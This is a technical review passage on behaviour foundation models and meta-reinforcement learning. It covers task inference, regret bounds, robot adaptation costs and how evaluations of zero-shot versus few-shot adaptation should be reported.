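
Here $m$ is the number of visits to $s^+$ relative to how common that state is in the data. The forward vector $F$ summarises where the agent will go, and the backward vector $B$ summarises the state it reaches. Averaging over the data distribution $\rho$ then gives

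$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big].$$

The task vector is thus an average of the backward vectors, weighted by reward. If the factorisation is exact, this procedure finds the optimal policy for any bounded reward function. In practice, the vectors have too few dimensions for an exact factorisation in a complex environment.

### Three sources of error

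Di Ventura and colleagues separate the performance loss into three parts. Reward error arises when the task vector cannot express the true reward, as with the misfit of 4/3 in the example. Approximation error arises because pre-training learns $\psi$, or $F$ and $B$, imperfectly from limited data. Inference error arises when the calculation that turns a reward into a policy is inexact.

For successor features with a policy for every $z$, the bound has only two terms:

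$$\lVert Q^*_r - Q^{\pi}_r\rVert \le C_1\,\lVert r - \phi\cdot z\rVert + C_2\,\lVert \psi - \tilde\psi\rVert ,$$

where $\tilde\psi$ is the learned version of $\psi$. The constant $C_1$ is $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 40 when $\gamma = 0.95$, so a small misfit in the reward can in the worst case cost a great deal of return. FB has no separate reward error because it doesn't assume a linear reward, but its imperfect factorisation produces inference error.

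Di Ventura and colleagues calculated these errors exactly in a grid world of four connected rooms. Longer feature vectors eliminated the reward error of successor features but increased the approximation error. With FB, longer vectors reduced the inference error and again increased the approximation error. The total error stayed roughly similar across methods.

### Who labels the states

Calculating $z$ takes little compute, but labelling the data with rewards may take a lot of work. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) used a buffer of about 500,000 samples for HumEnv, a benchmark with a simulated humanoid. A simulator can compute all those rewards automatically. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) points out that, outside simulation, the pre-training data may be unavailable or proprietary,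 and people may have to label the states. Judging success from a single camera image can also be difficult.

In principle, far fewer labels could be enough. Task vectors typically have hundreds of components, so if the reward were exactly linear in the features, a few hundred sufficiently different states would determine $z$. In the example, states A and B are enough to find the right $z$ for reward 1. For reward 2, the three possible pairs of states give $(2, -1)$, $(2, 3)$ and $(6, -1)$. More labels would produce a compromise between these answers but could not remove the misfit.

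### Benchmark results

*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods on 65 tasks. The paper's own method, also called TD-JEPA, learns features by predicting the features of the states that each policy will visit later. It uses one set of features to describe the agent's situation and another to define rewards. HILP, an earlier method, learns features in which the distance between two states reflects how long it takes to get from one to the other.

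The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies earn up to 1,000 points for movements such as walking or jumping, and from OGBench, where agents reach goals or manipulate objects. The agents observed either images or the state of the simulated body.

| Benchmark and observations | HILP | FB | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, body state | 620 | 648 | 661 |
| Control Suite, images | 391 | 456 | 629 |
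| OGBench, body state | 38.0% | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| OGBench, images | 32.6% | 39.9% | 41.3% |

TD-JEPA has a large lead only on Control Suite tasks with images. The OGBench averages also combine very different results. A behaviour foundation model can learn only from what its training data contain, whatever rewards it later receives. With images from the same medium-sized maze, TD-JEPA reached its goals in 96.7% of attempts after training on the "navigate" recordings, but in only 0.2% after training on the "explore" recordings.

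Asadulaev and colleagues found a different ranking in their tests on 16 Control Suite tasks with body-state observations, where FB averaged 592.5 and TD-JEPA 553.2. FB's lead came entirely from four tasks in which a point has to move through a maze. On the other 12, TD-JEPA averaged about 619 and FB about 570. Implementation also affects scores. When Bagatella and colleagues gave every method the same architecture and similar tuning, older methods scored 1.3 to 2.4 times as high in some image-based tests as they had in earlier papers.

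### Getting more from the same labels

A low score does not necessarily mean that the model has no good policy for the task, since least squares may have selected the wrong one. It minimises the average error in the reward, which is not the same as finding the policy with the highest return. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove that

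$$\text{loss of return} \le \lVert\Delta M\rVert_1 \cdot \lVert\Delta r\rVert_\infty ,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the error in the fitted reward and $\Delta M$ is the difference between the states that the selected policy visits and those that the optimal policy visits. A badly fitted reward therefore does no harm if it still leads the agent to the right states.

Their method, BLS, divides the labelled states into high-reward and low-reward groups. It starts from the least-squares solution and changes $z$ to widen the gap between the groups' fitted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original fit. BLS improved 18 of 20 Control Suite tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with dense rewards, which vary across most states. On OGBench, it raised the average for all five kinds of features tested, but some individual results did not improve. FB's success rate rose from 77.5% to 88.8% on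 one maze dataset and fell from 51.5% to 45.7% on another.

ZOL, the method of Asadulaev and colleagues, tackles the problem of rare states more directly. It uses FB to estimate how much more often a candidate policy would visit each state than the state appears in the data:

$$w_z(s) \approx (1-\gamma)\,\bar F_z\cdot B(s),$$

where $\bar F_z$ is the average forward vector over starting states. Weighting the labelled rewards by $w_z$ gives an estimate of the policy's return, which ZOL increases by adjusting $z$. A rare state then counts for a lot if the policy would spend much of its time there. On the 16 Control Suite tasks, ZOL raised FB's average from 592.5 to 627.2 without any further interaction with the environment. Its advantage on eight OGBench datasets was small, with a success rate of 47% against 45%.

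### Correcting the policy online

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, also searched for a better $z$, but let the agent act in the environment and learn from the rewards. They adjusted only the hundreds of components of $z$ and kept the policy network's millions of weights fixed. One of their algorithms, ReLA, trains a small extra network to predict the part of the return that the fitted reward leaves out. The other, LoLA, tries several values of $z$ close to the current one and moves towards those that give more reward.

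After 20 episodes, LoLA had improved on the original policies by about 10% in the Control Suite and 40% on the humanoid tasks. In one humanoid task, the return rose from 48.1 to 247.4 in 10 episodes. LoLA improved without an initial drop, whereas ReLA often got worse in the Control Suite before improving. Fine-tuning the entire policy network caused much larger drops. On the humanoid, the agent lost its initial ability within a few steps and did not quickly recover. But LoLA needs to reset the environment to states the agent has visited before, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot.

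Sikchi and colleagues also investigated why the original policies fell short. They ran a much longer search over $z$, using either the true reward or the fitted one. The true reward consistently worked better, which points to error in the fitted reward. But for two of the three models, even an offline search with the fitted reward improved performance by about 10–15%, so pre-training had not produced the best policies even for the rewards the model itself generated.

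The gains from online correction vary between tests. In the Control Suite comparison by Asadulaev and colleagues, LoLA raised FB's average by only 4%, and ReLA lowered it by 1%. On OGBench, where rewards are sparse, both did worse than the unmodified FB policy. Bagatella and colleagues fine-tuned TD-JEPA with ordinary reinforcement learning and found that it learned much faster than an agent starting from scratch, often even when the image-processing part of the network stayed fixed. All these agents already had labelled data before their first test episode, so the improvement measures what experience adds to those labels.

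### Inferring the reward while acting

Rupf and colleagues removed the labelled dataset altogether. Their method, OptiBFM (written "OpTI-BFM" in their paper), starts with no information about the reward and updates its estimate of $z$ after every step:

$$\hat z_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{i\le t}\phi(s_i)\,r_i, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i\le t}\phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top .$$

This is the same least-squares fit with a small penalty, set by $\lambda$, that keeps the solution well defined when there are few data. The matrix $V_t$ records which combinations of features the agent has already seen. To decide what to do next, OptiBFM looks for the $z$ that maximises

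$$\psi(s_t,z)\cdot\hat z_{t-1} + \beta_t\sqrt{\psi(s_t,z)^\top V_{t-1}^{-1}\,\psi(s_t,z)} .$$

The term before the plus sign is the policy's predicted return under the current estimate. The square root is large for policies that would collect unfamiliar features, so the agent tries behaviour that could still be good. A simpler version samples $z$ from a distribution around the estimate, much like PEARL's posterior sampling.

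For a version that updates $z$ once per episode, Rupf and colleagues prove that total regret, the return lost compared with always using the correct task vector, grows no faster than $d\sqrt n$ over $n$ episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. The proof assumes perfect pre-training and a reward that is linear in the features apart from random noise. In Control Suite experiments where these assumptions did not hold, OptiBFM identified the task within a handful of episodes and eventually matched or exceeded the standard offline method, which used far more labelled data.

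Grigsby and colleagues distinguish zero-shot RL from zero-shot generalisation because the standard zero-shot RL procedure supplies reward labels before the first episode. Without those labels, a behaviour foundation model starts its first episode with no information about which policy to use, and its later improvement is few-shot adaptation. It can then be compared fairly with meta-RL, since both must learn about the reward from their own experience.

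OptiBFM still lacks knowledge of what new rewards are likely to look like, which meta-RL can learn from its training tasks. Suppose each box in the eight-box room has its own feature. After finding a reward of 1, OptiBFM may keep opening other boxes because its linear model doesn't encode that only one box gives a reward. An agent trained on many such rooms can learn to stop searching once it finds the reward. OptiBFM also could not use the note in the envelope, since it updates $z$ only from rewards.

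### New rewards and new environments

Grigsby and colleagues compared the two approaches in ColorGrid, a square grid in which every cell has a hidden reward. The agent should find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. It doesn't see its true position, because a hidden permutation scrambles the cells. Movement within a cell looks smooth, but crossing into the next cell makes the observed position jump elsewhere on the grid. The permutation determines the environment and the cell values determine the reward function, so the researchers could vary the two separately. A 9-by-9 grid has 81! possible permutations, a 121-digit number.

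The agents trained on large sets of recorded random movements and then had six 80-step episodes in each test task. The meta-RL agent was a variant of RL² adapted to learn from recordings. The behaviour foundation model was the better of FB and TD-JEPA, and it used OptiBFM for online inference.

| Training data | Behaviour foundation model | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|
| one environment, few reward functions | adapts to new rewards | overfits |
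| one environment, many reward functions | adapts equally well | improves on new rewards |
| many environments, few reward functions | fails | still struggles with new rewards |
| many environments, many reward functions | fails | generalises best |

The behaviour foundation model ignored the reward labels in training, so every reward function was new to it. It was still improving when the six episodes ended. Meta-RL could adapt faster to familiar kinds of reward because it had learned which rewards were likely. The comparison put meta-RL at a slight disadvantage, since it benefits from collecting its own training data. Doing so improved its performance substantially in a smaller ColorGrid.

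The behaviour foundation model failed when its training data came from several environments. The task vector describes only the reward, so the policy has no information about how its movements will change what it observes. As when gravity and friction are hidden, every policy in the family therefore becomes a compromise between the environments and may suit none of them.

To correct this, Grigsby and colleagues added a network that estimates the environment from the agent's recent history. They trained it to infer which action led from one observation to the next and to predict a compressed version of the next observation. The policy receives the network's estimate as part of the state. In ColorGrid, this restored adaptation across environments, and performance on new tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew.

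The same idea helped a simulated humanoid robot that had to copy recorded human movements under varying wind and gravity. A single model trained across these conditions had an average position error of 132.7, compared with 117.2 for a model trained without the variation. Adding the history network reduced the error to 121.5. Under wind and gravity outside the training range, it reduced the error only from 151.6 to 145.9.

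### MetaBFM

MetaBFM combines this network with meta-RL. A single policy learns to maximise a mixture of two value estimates:

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{SF}} + \alpha\,Q_R .$$

$Q_{\text{SF}}$ is the usual estimate $\psi\cdot z$. $Q_R$ predicts future rewards of the form $(1-\beta)\,r_i + \beta\,r_e$, where $r_e$ is the task reward and $r_i$ is an artificial reward for exploration. The agent earns $r_i$ by reaching states it has not visited in its current lifetime and by encountering transitions it predicts badly. During training, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary at random and the policy receives both as inputs, so users can change its behaviour at test time without retraining it.

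| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infers $z$ from rewards and follows the matching policy |
| 1 | 0 | explores |
| 1 | 1 | follows rewards as an ordinary meta-RL agent does |

In one test, a point had to reach a hidden goal on a circle while an unknown wind pushed it off course. The training goals covered three quarters of the circle. For new goals in those quarters, MetaBFM in reward-following mode did almost as well as meta-RL. For goals in the quarter left out of training, meta-RL adapted poorly, while MetaBFM did much better by inferring $z$. MetaBFM kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although it had trained with lifetimes of only three episodes.

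A two-legged walker gave similar results. The agents trained on 10,000 randomly varied bodies, always with a reward for walking forwards, and then had to control new bodies. MetaBFM in reward-following mode matched meta-RL at walking forwards, while inferring $z$ worked noticeably less well. The meta-RL agent did not respond when the reward changed to walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. MetaBFM learned these behaviours by inferring $z$, again over many more episodes than the two in each training lifetime.

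On Meta-World's 50 robot manipulation tasks, MetaBFM matched meta-RL on the 45 kinds of task used in training, but failed on the other five in both reward-following and inference modes. Grigsby and colleagues then replaced the reward in all 50 environments with one for moving the gripper to a hidden target. MetaBFM improved steadily by inferring $z$, while its other two modes stayed close to chance. The researchers had placed the targets only near positions that the arm reached while exploring, so the movements were familiar. Because of the compute required, these results come from a single training run.

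The amount of randomness in the choice of $z$ also affected how quickly the agent adapted. On the 45 training tasks, an agent with little randomness settled on an estimate early and soon stopped improving. More randomness made the second episode worse but allowed steady improvement over 25 episodes.

The method also requires choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Reward-following works best when the new reward resembles those in training, and inferring $z$ works best otherwise, but it may be unclear which case applies. Grigsby and colleagues suggest selecting the values on validation tasks or developing a rule that adjusts them during deployment.

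## What adaptation costs in data and episodes

Training an agent before deployment takes simulated steps and computing time. Adapting it to a new task then takes experience, which on a robot means hours of practice and often a person to supervise it. While the agent is still learning, it also collects less reward than it would if it already knew the task. A method can do well in one of these three respects and badly in another. RL², for example, needs only a few episodes in a new task but a great deal of training beforehand, while learning from scratch needs no earlier training but many episodes in the new task.

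### Eight episodes in the box room

An agent's regret is the return it loses while learning, compared with the best policy for the task. Suppose an agent has a lifetime of eight episodes in the eight-box room, without a note. If it has memory, it can open a new box each episode until it finds the reward, then keep opening that box. When the reward is in the $h$-th box it tries, it earns $9-h$, so its average return is $(8+7+\dots+1)/8 = 4.5$.

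| Agent | Return over 8 episodes | Regret over 8 episodes | Regret over 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the location | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches, then reuses the right box | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Has no memory | 1 | 7 | 87.5 |

The searching agent succeeds in 1/8 of first episodes, 2/8 of second episodes and so on, until it always succeeds from the eighth episode onward. Its total regret then stays at 3.5, so its average regret per episode falls the more episodes it spends on the same task. The memoryless agent's regret grows by 7/8 every episode.

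Training can shorten the search if the rooms have something in common. Suppose box 1 holds the reward in half of all rooms, and the other seven boxes are equally likely in the rest. An agent that has learned this opens box 1 first, which cuts its average regret from 3.5 to 2 rewards per room, however long it stays.

### What a zero-shot policy costs in training

If the agent cannot practise in the new task, it has to learn everything during training. Ye and colleagues proved that finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best average return requires a number of training tasks that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. Their proof assumes that the training and test tasks come from the same distribution, and that each task has $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, with an expected total reward of at most 1.

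The algorithm has to play each of these tasks many times. It records where every action leads and adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. It then plays the policy with the highest average estimate once in every training task and repeats the process. Each task takes at most on the order of $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total number of episodes therefore grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes.

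With $S=100$, $A=4$, $H=20$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the upper bounds are 800,000 tasks and 1.6 billion episodes per task, ignoring constants and logarithms. Real agents need far fewer of both, because the bounds cover the worst case, in which nothing learned in one state applies to another. The bounds are more useful for showing how the numbers of tasks and episodes grow than for predicting them.

Extra training tasks also help less if they are unlike the test task. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the return of any policy changes by at most $L\,d$ between two tasks at distance $d$. It also assumes that the agent is within $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ of the optimum on every training task $z_i$. Together these assumptions imply

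$$\text{loss on the test task} \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2L \min_i d(z_i, z_{\text{test}}).$$

The factor of 2 appears because the distance can affect both the agent's return and the best possible return. A larger model can reduce only $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$, so reducing the distance term requires a training task closer to the test task. The smoothness assumption may fail when tasks differ abruptly.

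*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar limit for agents that do adapt. Part of its error bound shrinks as the number of training tasks grows, but the rest stays above zero even with infinitely many training tasks, because the agent still has to adapt to each task from limited experience.

### Policy collection-elimination

When the agent may practise in the test task, Ye and colleagues measure its regret over $K$ test episodes. All $K$ episodes are scored, so none of them are free exploration. Without pre-training, the standard bound on regret is of order $\sqrt{SAHK}$. Their algorithm, policy collection-elimination, reduces this to order $\sqrt{CK}$, ignoring logarithms, where $C$ is the smallest number of tasks whose combined probability exceeds $1 - 1/\sqrt K$.

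The collection stage takes place before deployment:

1. Sample a set of training tasks and learn a near-optimal policy for each.
2. Run every policy in every sampled task and record its average return.
3. Count policy $j$ as covering task $i$ if its return there is close both to the best return for task $i$ and to what policy $j$ earns in its own task.
4. Find a small set of policies that covers nearly all the sampled tasks, and store each with its expected return.
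5. If the sample is too small for the set to be reliable, double it and repeat.

The elimination stage takes place in the test task:

1. Run the stored policy with the highest expected return.
2. After each episode, compare its average return so far with the expected figure.
3. If the difference is too large to be chance, discard the policy and move to the next.

Suppose the stored policies have expected returns of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The agent runs the first, but it averages only 0.4, so the agent switches to the second, which averages 0.7, as expected. It doesn't need to try the third. If one of the three policies suits the task and its expected return is accurate, a policy that achieves the highest remaining expected return must be at least about as good as that one. The agent can therefore stop searching without learning how the environment works.

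With $S=100$, $A=4$, $H=20$, $C=8$ and $K=100{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are

$$\sqrt{SAHK} = \sqrt{800{,}000{,}000} \approx 28{,}000, \qquad \sqrt{CK} = \sqrt{800{,}000} \approx 900 .$$

This is an average loss per episode of 0.28 without pre-training and 0.009 with it, out of a maximum reward of 1. These figures omit some factors in the bounds, though. The full bound for policy collection-elimination includes a factor of $\log K$, which alone would raise 900 to about 10,000.

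The guarantee also does not ensure few-shot adaptation. For $K = 100{,}000$, the algorithm's threshold lets it keep a policy for about 160 episodes if the average return is 0.5 below the expected figure, and for about 27,000 if it is 0.05 below. The smaller shortfall takes longer to detect but loses less return per episode. Pre-training also needs on the order of $C \cdot K$ sampled tasks, which is 800,000 in this example, nearly all of them repeats of the same eight.

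No algorithm can do much better in general. Ye and colleagues prove that for any method of pre-training and adaptation, there is a distribution of tasks on which regret is at least of order $\sqrt{CK}$ or $K$, whichever is smaller.

### Why the advantage can fade

Knowledge from training helps most in the first episodes on a new task. Ye and colleagues show that for some sets of tasks, even exact knowledge of the task distribution reduces regret by at most a constant factor as the number of episodes $K$ goes to infinity. They prove a bound of 16 on this factor and conjecture that its true value could be arbitrarily close to 1, which would mean almost no long-run benefit.

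Prior training provides a fixed amount of information, while the agent's own experience keeps growing. An agent without prior knowledge can only guess in a single episode, but after a million episodes it has learned most of what prior training could have provided.

As a simple model, suppose regret over $K$ episodes is $\sqrt K$ without prior knowledge, and training is worth 10,000 episodes of experience in the new task. Regret with training is then $\sqrt{K + 10{,}000} - 100$.

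| Test episodes | Regret without training | Regret with training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 41 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 1.1 |

The theorem concerns a hard set of tasks in which regret keeps growing forever. It does not cover the eight-box room, where regret stops growing once the agent finds the reward. If box 1 held the reward in 99% of rooms, an agent that knew this would have an average regret of 0.04, compared with 3.5 for one that searched in random order. This ratio of nearly 90 would last for the whole lifetime.

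Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, examine when such lasting gains are possible. They assume that the agent knows every task in a finite set of $M$ tasks but not which one it is in. Even then, in the worst case, regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes. It grows only logarithmically if, for every pair of tasks, the agent can reach a state where at least one action has noticeably different results in the two tasks.

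An earlier algorithm uses this condition. It picks two candidate tasks, goes to the state where they differ most, and repeats the revealing action until it can rule one of them out. When a single candidate remains, the agent follows the best policy for that task. Going from a thousand to a million episodes doubles a logarithmic regret but multiplies a square-root regret by about 32. The benefit of training, compared with the worst case for learning from scratch, then grows without limit as episodes increase. In the hard set, the benefit of prior knowledge fades because the agent has to make ever finer distinctions between tasks, which a minimum difference between them makes unnecessary.

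Mutti and Tamar prove that under this condition alone, regret must still grow at least in proportion to the number of candidate tasks, $M$. They also identify kinds of structure that avoid this growth. In one, a single test can rule out a large share of the candidates. In another, a few "revealing policies" gather enough information to identify any task. In a room with 1,024 boxes, opening them one at a time finds the reward after 511.5 failures on average. Repeatedly testing which half of the remaining boxes holds the reward would identify the right box in 10 steps, and reading a note that gives its location would take one.

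Prior knowledge that is slightly wrong can become a handicap in a long lifetime. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) studies an agent that learns features in training and then uses them in a new bandit task. Its bound on regret after $t$ steps has the form

$$a\,t + k\sqrt t ,$$

where $k$ is the number of features and $a$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ with the number of pre-training steps $T$. The $k\sqrt t$ term is the cost of learning the new task, and $a\,t$ is the cost of errors in the features, which continue at every step. With $k=10$ and $a=0.01$, the second cost overtakes the first after a million steps. Doubling the pre-training doubles that period. An agent that could also correct its features would avoid this particular problem, but it would have more to learn.

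### When the training pays for itself

Meta-training is worthwhile only if the agent will face enough new tasks. Let $E$ be the extra cost of training the agent to adapt, $s_0$ the number of steps needed to learn a new task without that training, and $s_1$ the number needed with it. Over $n$ tasks, the total costs are $n s_0$ and $E + n s_1$. They are equal at

$$n^* = \frac{E}{s_0 - s_1}.$$

If meta-training takes 100 billion steps, learning a task from scratch takes 10 million, and adaptation takes negligibly few, the break-even point is $10^{11}/10^7 = 10{,}000$ tasks.

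This figure depends heavily on the alternative to meta-training. If ordinary pre-training took 20 billion steps and developers could then fine-tune the agent on a new task in 100,000, meta-training would take 80 billion steps more than pre-training and save only 100,000 per task. It would take 800,000 tasks to recover the extra steps.

The formula also gives all steps equal weight. At 10 actions per second, 10 million steps on a real robot take more than 11 days of continuous operation, while simulators can run many copies of a task at once. If a real step is given 1,000 times the weight of a simulated one, the break-even point in the original example drops from 10,000 tasks to 10. Meta-training in simulation can therefore make sense for a robot even when it would be wasteful for a video game.

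Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, derive another kind of break-even point, the number of tasks an agent must meet before what it learns from them makes it better than an agent that starts each task afresh. They assume that the optimal values of actions depend on parameters that differ between tasks but come from one bell-shaped distribution. The agent learns the early tasks separately, averages the parameters it finds, and uses that average as its initial belief in later tasks.

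If the agent already knows how widely the parameters vary, the bounds favour this approach after about $H^2$ tasks, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. If it also has to estimate the variation, they require about $N^2H^2$ tasks, where $N$ is the number of episodes in each task. With 20 steps and 10 episodes, that is 400 tasks in the first case and 40,000 in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. Estimating the variation can therefore take many more tasks than estimating the average. The algorithm deliberately overstates the variation so that an agent with a poor estimate does not become too confident.

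### Measured costs on robots

The clearest recent measurements of adaptation come from robotics, because robots practise in real time. Several companies and laboratories now start from a large pretrained model and report how much data they need to adapt it to a new task.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (2026) describes a model that watches one video of a task and then attempts it without updating its weights. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) tests this approach and very brief fine-tuning. Generalist used an hour of robot data per task for its earlier model, GEN-1. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that practises by reinforcement learning. The systems attempted different tasks, so their success rates cannot be used to rank them.

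| System | Data from the new task | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | one video | 66% of steps | 9% with a written instruction |
| GEN-1.5, weights fixed | one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% | |
| GEN-1.5, 10 gradient steps | 5 minutes, or about 50 demonstrations | 83% | |
| GEN-1 | 1 hour of robot data | 99% | 64% for earlier models |
| EXPO-FT | 14 to 35 minutes of practice, after demonstrations | 30 out of 30 in all eight tasks | 20.5 out of 30 on average before practice |

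With S1 and GEN-1.5, a human demonstration supplies the information that the agent would otherwise have to find by trial and error. In one of Skild AI's tests, the robot began potting a plant 11 minutes after a person started recording the demonstration video. The company estimates that its language-prompted model would need about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match the result from one video. With 2,000 demonstrations, that model reached 86%, which was better than the result from one video.

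Skild AI trained both models on the same data, up to 100,000 hours of it, with the same computing power, so the video-prompted model needed almost no extra training. Its 66% score is a success rate for individual steps, and testers corrected failures during a task so that they could grade every step. If steps succeeded independently at that rate, a robot without help would complete a ten-step task less than 2% of the time.

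GEN-1.5 had been in pre-training for more than eight months, and Generalist did not design that training to teach adaptation. Ten gradient steps changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly drew on skills the model already had from this long pre-training. The tasks were also short and simple, such as opening a jar.

EXPO-FT starts from π0.5, which generates several short sequences of movements for each decision. A small network produces a limited correction to each sequence. Another network estimates how likely each original or corrected sequence is to succeed, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate. As the robot practises, the system trains all these networks on the results. The eight tasks included flipping a plastic egg, potting a pool ball and plugging in a string of lights. Practice took 19.1 minutes on average.

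Pretraining made a large difference. On four of the tasks, a method without a pretrained policy averaged only 5.5 successes in 30 attempts after the standard amount of practice. It failed every attempt to pick up a cube, but succeeded in 27 out of 30 after additional practice.

The 19.1 minutes do not include much of the work. If π0.5 could not already do a task reasonably well, Dong and colleagues first trained it on demonstrations until it succeeded about 40% of the time. They also wrote a program to detect success in each task. During practice, a person corrected the robot, often at first and eventually not at all, and people had to reset the scene between some attempts.

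Physical Intelligence's *RL Token* (2026) reports a similar amount of practice. Its method improved performance on four precise tasks, such as installing a screw and inserting an Ethernet plug, within minutes to a few hours. It trains only small networks that use a compressed signal from the large model and keeps the resulting behaviour close to the original.

Adaptation also takes computing power. For one robot model, *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) reports two days of pre-training and eight hours of fine-tuning, each on eight GPUs. If every new task needed its own fine-tuning run, six tasks would take as much computing power as pre-training.

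Keeping the weights fixed, as in the VLRLA robot experiments, avoids these runs but makes the agent's history longer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) points out that the history grows with the number of episodes times their length, and the computation for a standard transformer's attention grows with the square of the history's length. Ten times as many episodes therefore take about 100 times as much computation. Dropping old data is risky because the earliest episodes, when the agent explored most, often contain the most information about the task.

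### Whether to let a deployed agent adapt

Regret counts every mistake only as lost reward, even one that cannot be undone. Suppose one of the seven boxes without a reward contains a charge that destroys the robot. An agent that searches over eight episodes is equally likely to find the reward or the charge first, so it earns 3 on average and destroys the robot half the time. An agent that always opens the same box earns 1 on average, but destroys the robot in only one room out of eight.

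Which is better depends on the value of the robot. In episode $h$, a new box is as likely to contain the charge as the reward, and finding the reward is worth $9-h$ rewards over the rest of the lifetime. The agent should therefore open the box only if the robot is worth less than that. If the robot is worth 5.5 rewards, the agent should try at most three boxes. If it is worth more than 8, the agent should open none. A longer lifetime would justify more exploration, because the agent would have more time to use what it found.

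Another reason to forbid adaptation is that repeating a safety audit after every update can take a long time. After 30 successes in a row, as in the EXPO-FT tests, the true failure rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. At 30 seconds per attempt, that means two and a half hours of testing after 19 minutes of practice.

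Adaptation through memory does not remove this problem. The weights stay the same, so developers can audit them once, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its experience. The audit would have to cover the histories the agent might build up in use, including misleading ones.

Forbidding adaptation does not make an agent safe, because an unsuitable policy will repeat its mistakes in every episode. Training cannot prevent this when tasks look alike but require different actions. Skild AI argues that robots will never keep up with changing workplaces if every change requires new data, fine-tuning and validation. Its answer is to show the robot a video. This avoids trial and error, but how well the robot will perform the new task remains uncertain.

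For tasks in which a large loss is unacceptable, Ye and colleagues recommend improving the policy in an environment close to the real one, instead of training on a wide variety of tasks and hoping that the result transfers. A factory could let a robot practise on a copy of the workstation, with a person ready to intervene, then freeze and test the policy before use. The factory would have to do this practice and verification once per task, and the robot's early mistakes would not affect customers. This works only if the copy includes whatever makes the real task different. A household robot can learn where a family keeps its pans only in that family's kitchen, where opening the wrong cupboard does little harm.

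## How evaluations separate the two abilities

A robot that succeeds in 60% of its attempts at new tasks may have succeeded at that rate from the start, or it may have failed most first attempts and very few later ones. Researchers can distinguish these cases using scores for individual episodes, but those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run.

### What a test has to report

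Five details determine what a score means:

- what the agent knows about the task before it acts
- how many episodes it gets, and whether it knows this number
- whether its memory survives a reset
- whether its weights change during the test
- which episodes count towards the score

A result of "70% success with three attempts" could mean that the agent succeeded in 70% of third attempts, in 70% of all attempts, or at least once in 70% of the tasks. An agent that guesses with a one-in-three chance of success each time would score about 70% on the last measure.

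How an agent should behave depends on how many episodes it has. In the eight-box room with the envelope, the best agent scores 0 in the first of eight episodes because it reads the note, even though it is no worse at acting on first exposure. To measure zero-shot generalisation in an agent that can plan across episodes, researchers should therefore give it only one episode and tell it so.

Tests also differ in what stays the same after a reset. If every object returns to its old place, an agent can improve by remembering a route. If the objects move and only the rules stay the same, it must learn something about the rules to improve.

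Results can depend on the version of the benchmark. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that numerous undocumented changes to Meta-World, a set of robot manipulation tasks, had prevented fair comparisons between algorithms. They released a new version that can reproduce the earlier results. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* points out that many papers also present their performance measures only in figures or captions, without defining them mathematically.

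### Two agents and five measures

Two hypothetical agents each get three episodes in every test task. Averaged across these tasks, agent A scores 0.6 in every episode, while agent B scores 0.4 in the first, 0.7 in the second and 0.8 in the third. In first episodes on their training tasks, A averages 0.9 and B averages 0.5.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-episode score | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
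| Last-episode score | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |
| Total return | 1.8 | 1.9 | B |
| Improvement from first to last | 0 | 0.4 | B |
| Generalisation gap in the first episode | 0.3 | 0.1 | B |

A is better at zero-shot generalisation, and only B adapts. Which agent is more useful depends on how long it will spend on each task. After two episodes, A leads on total return by 1.2 to 1.1. Over ten episodes, B would lead by 7.5 to 6 if it kept scoring 0.8. Regret ranks the agents the same way as total return, because it is each agent's total subtracted from the same best possible value.

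The last row shows why the generalisation gap is a poor measure on its own. B has the smaller gap only because it did badly on its training tasks too.

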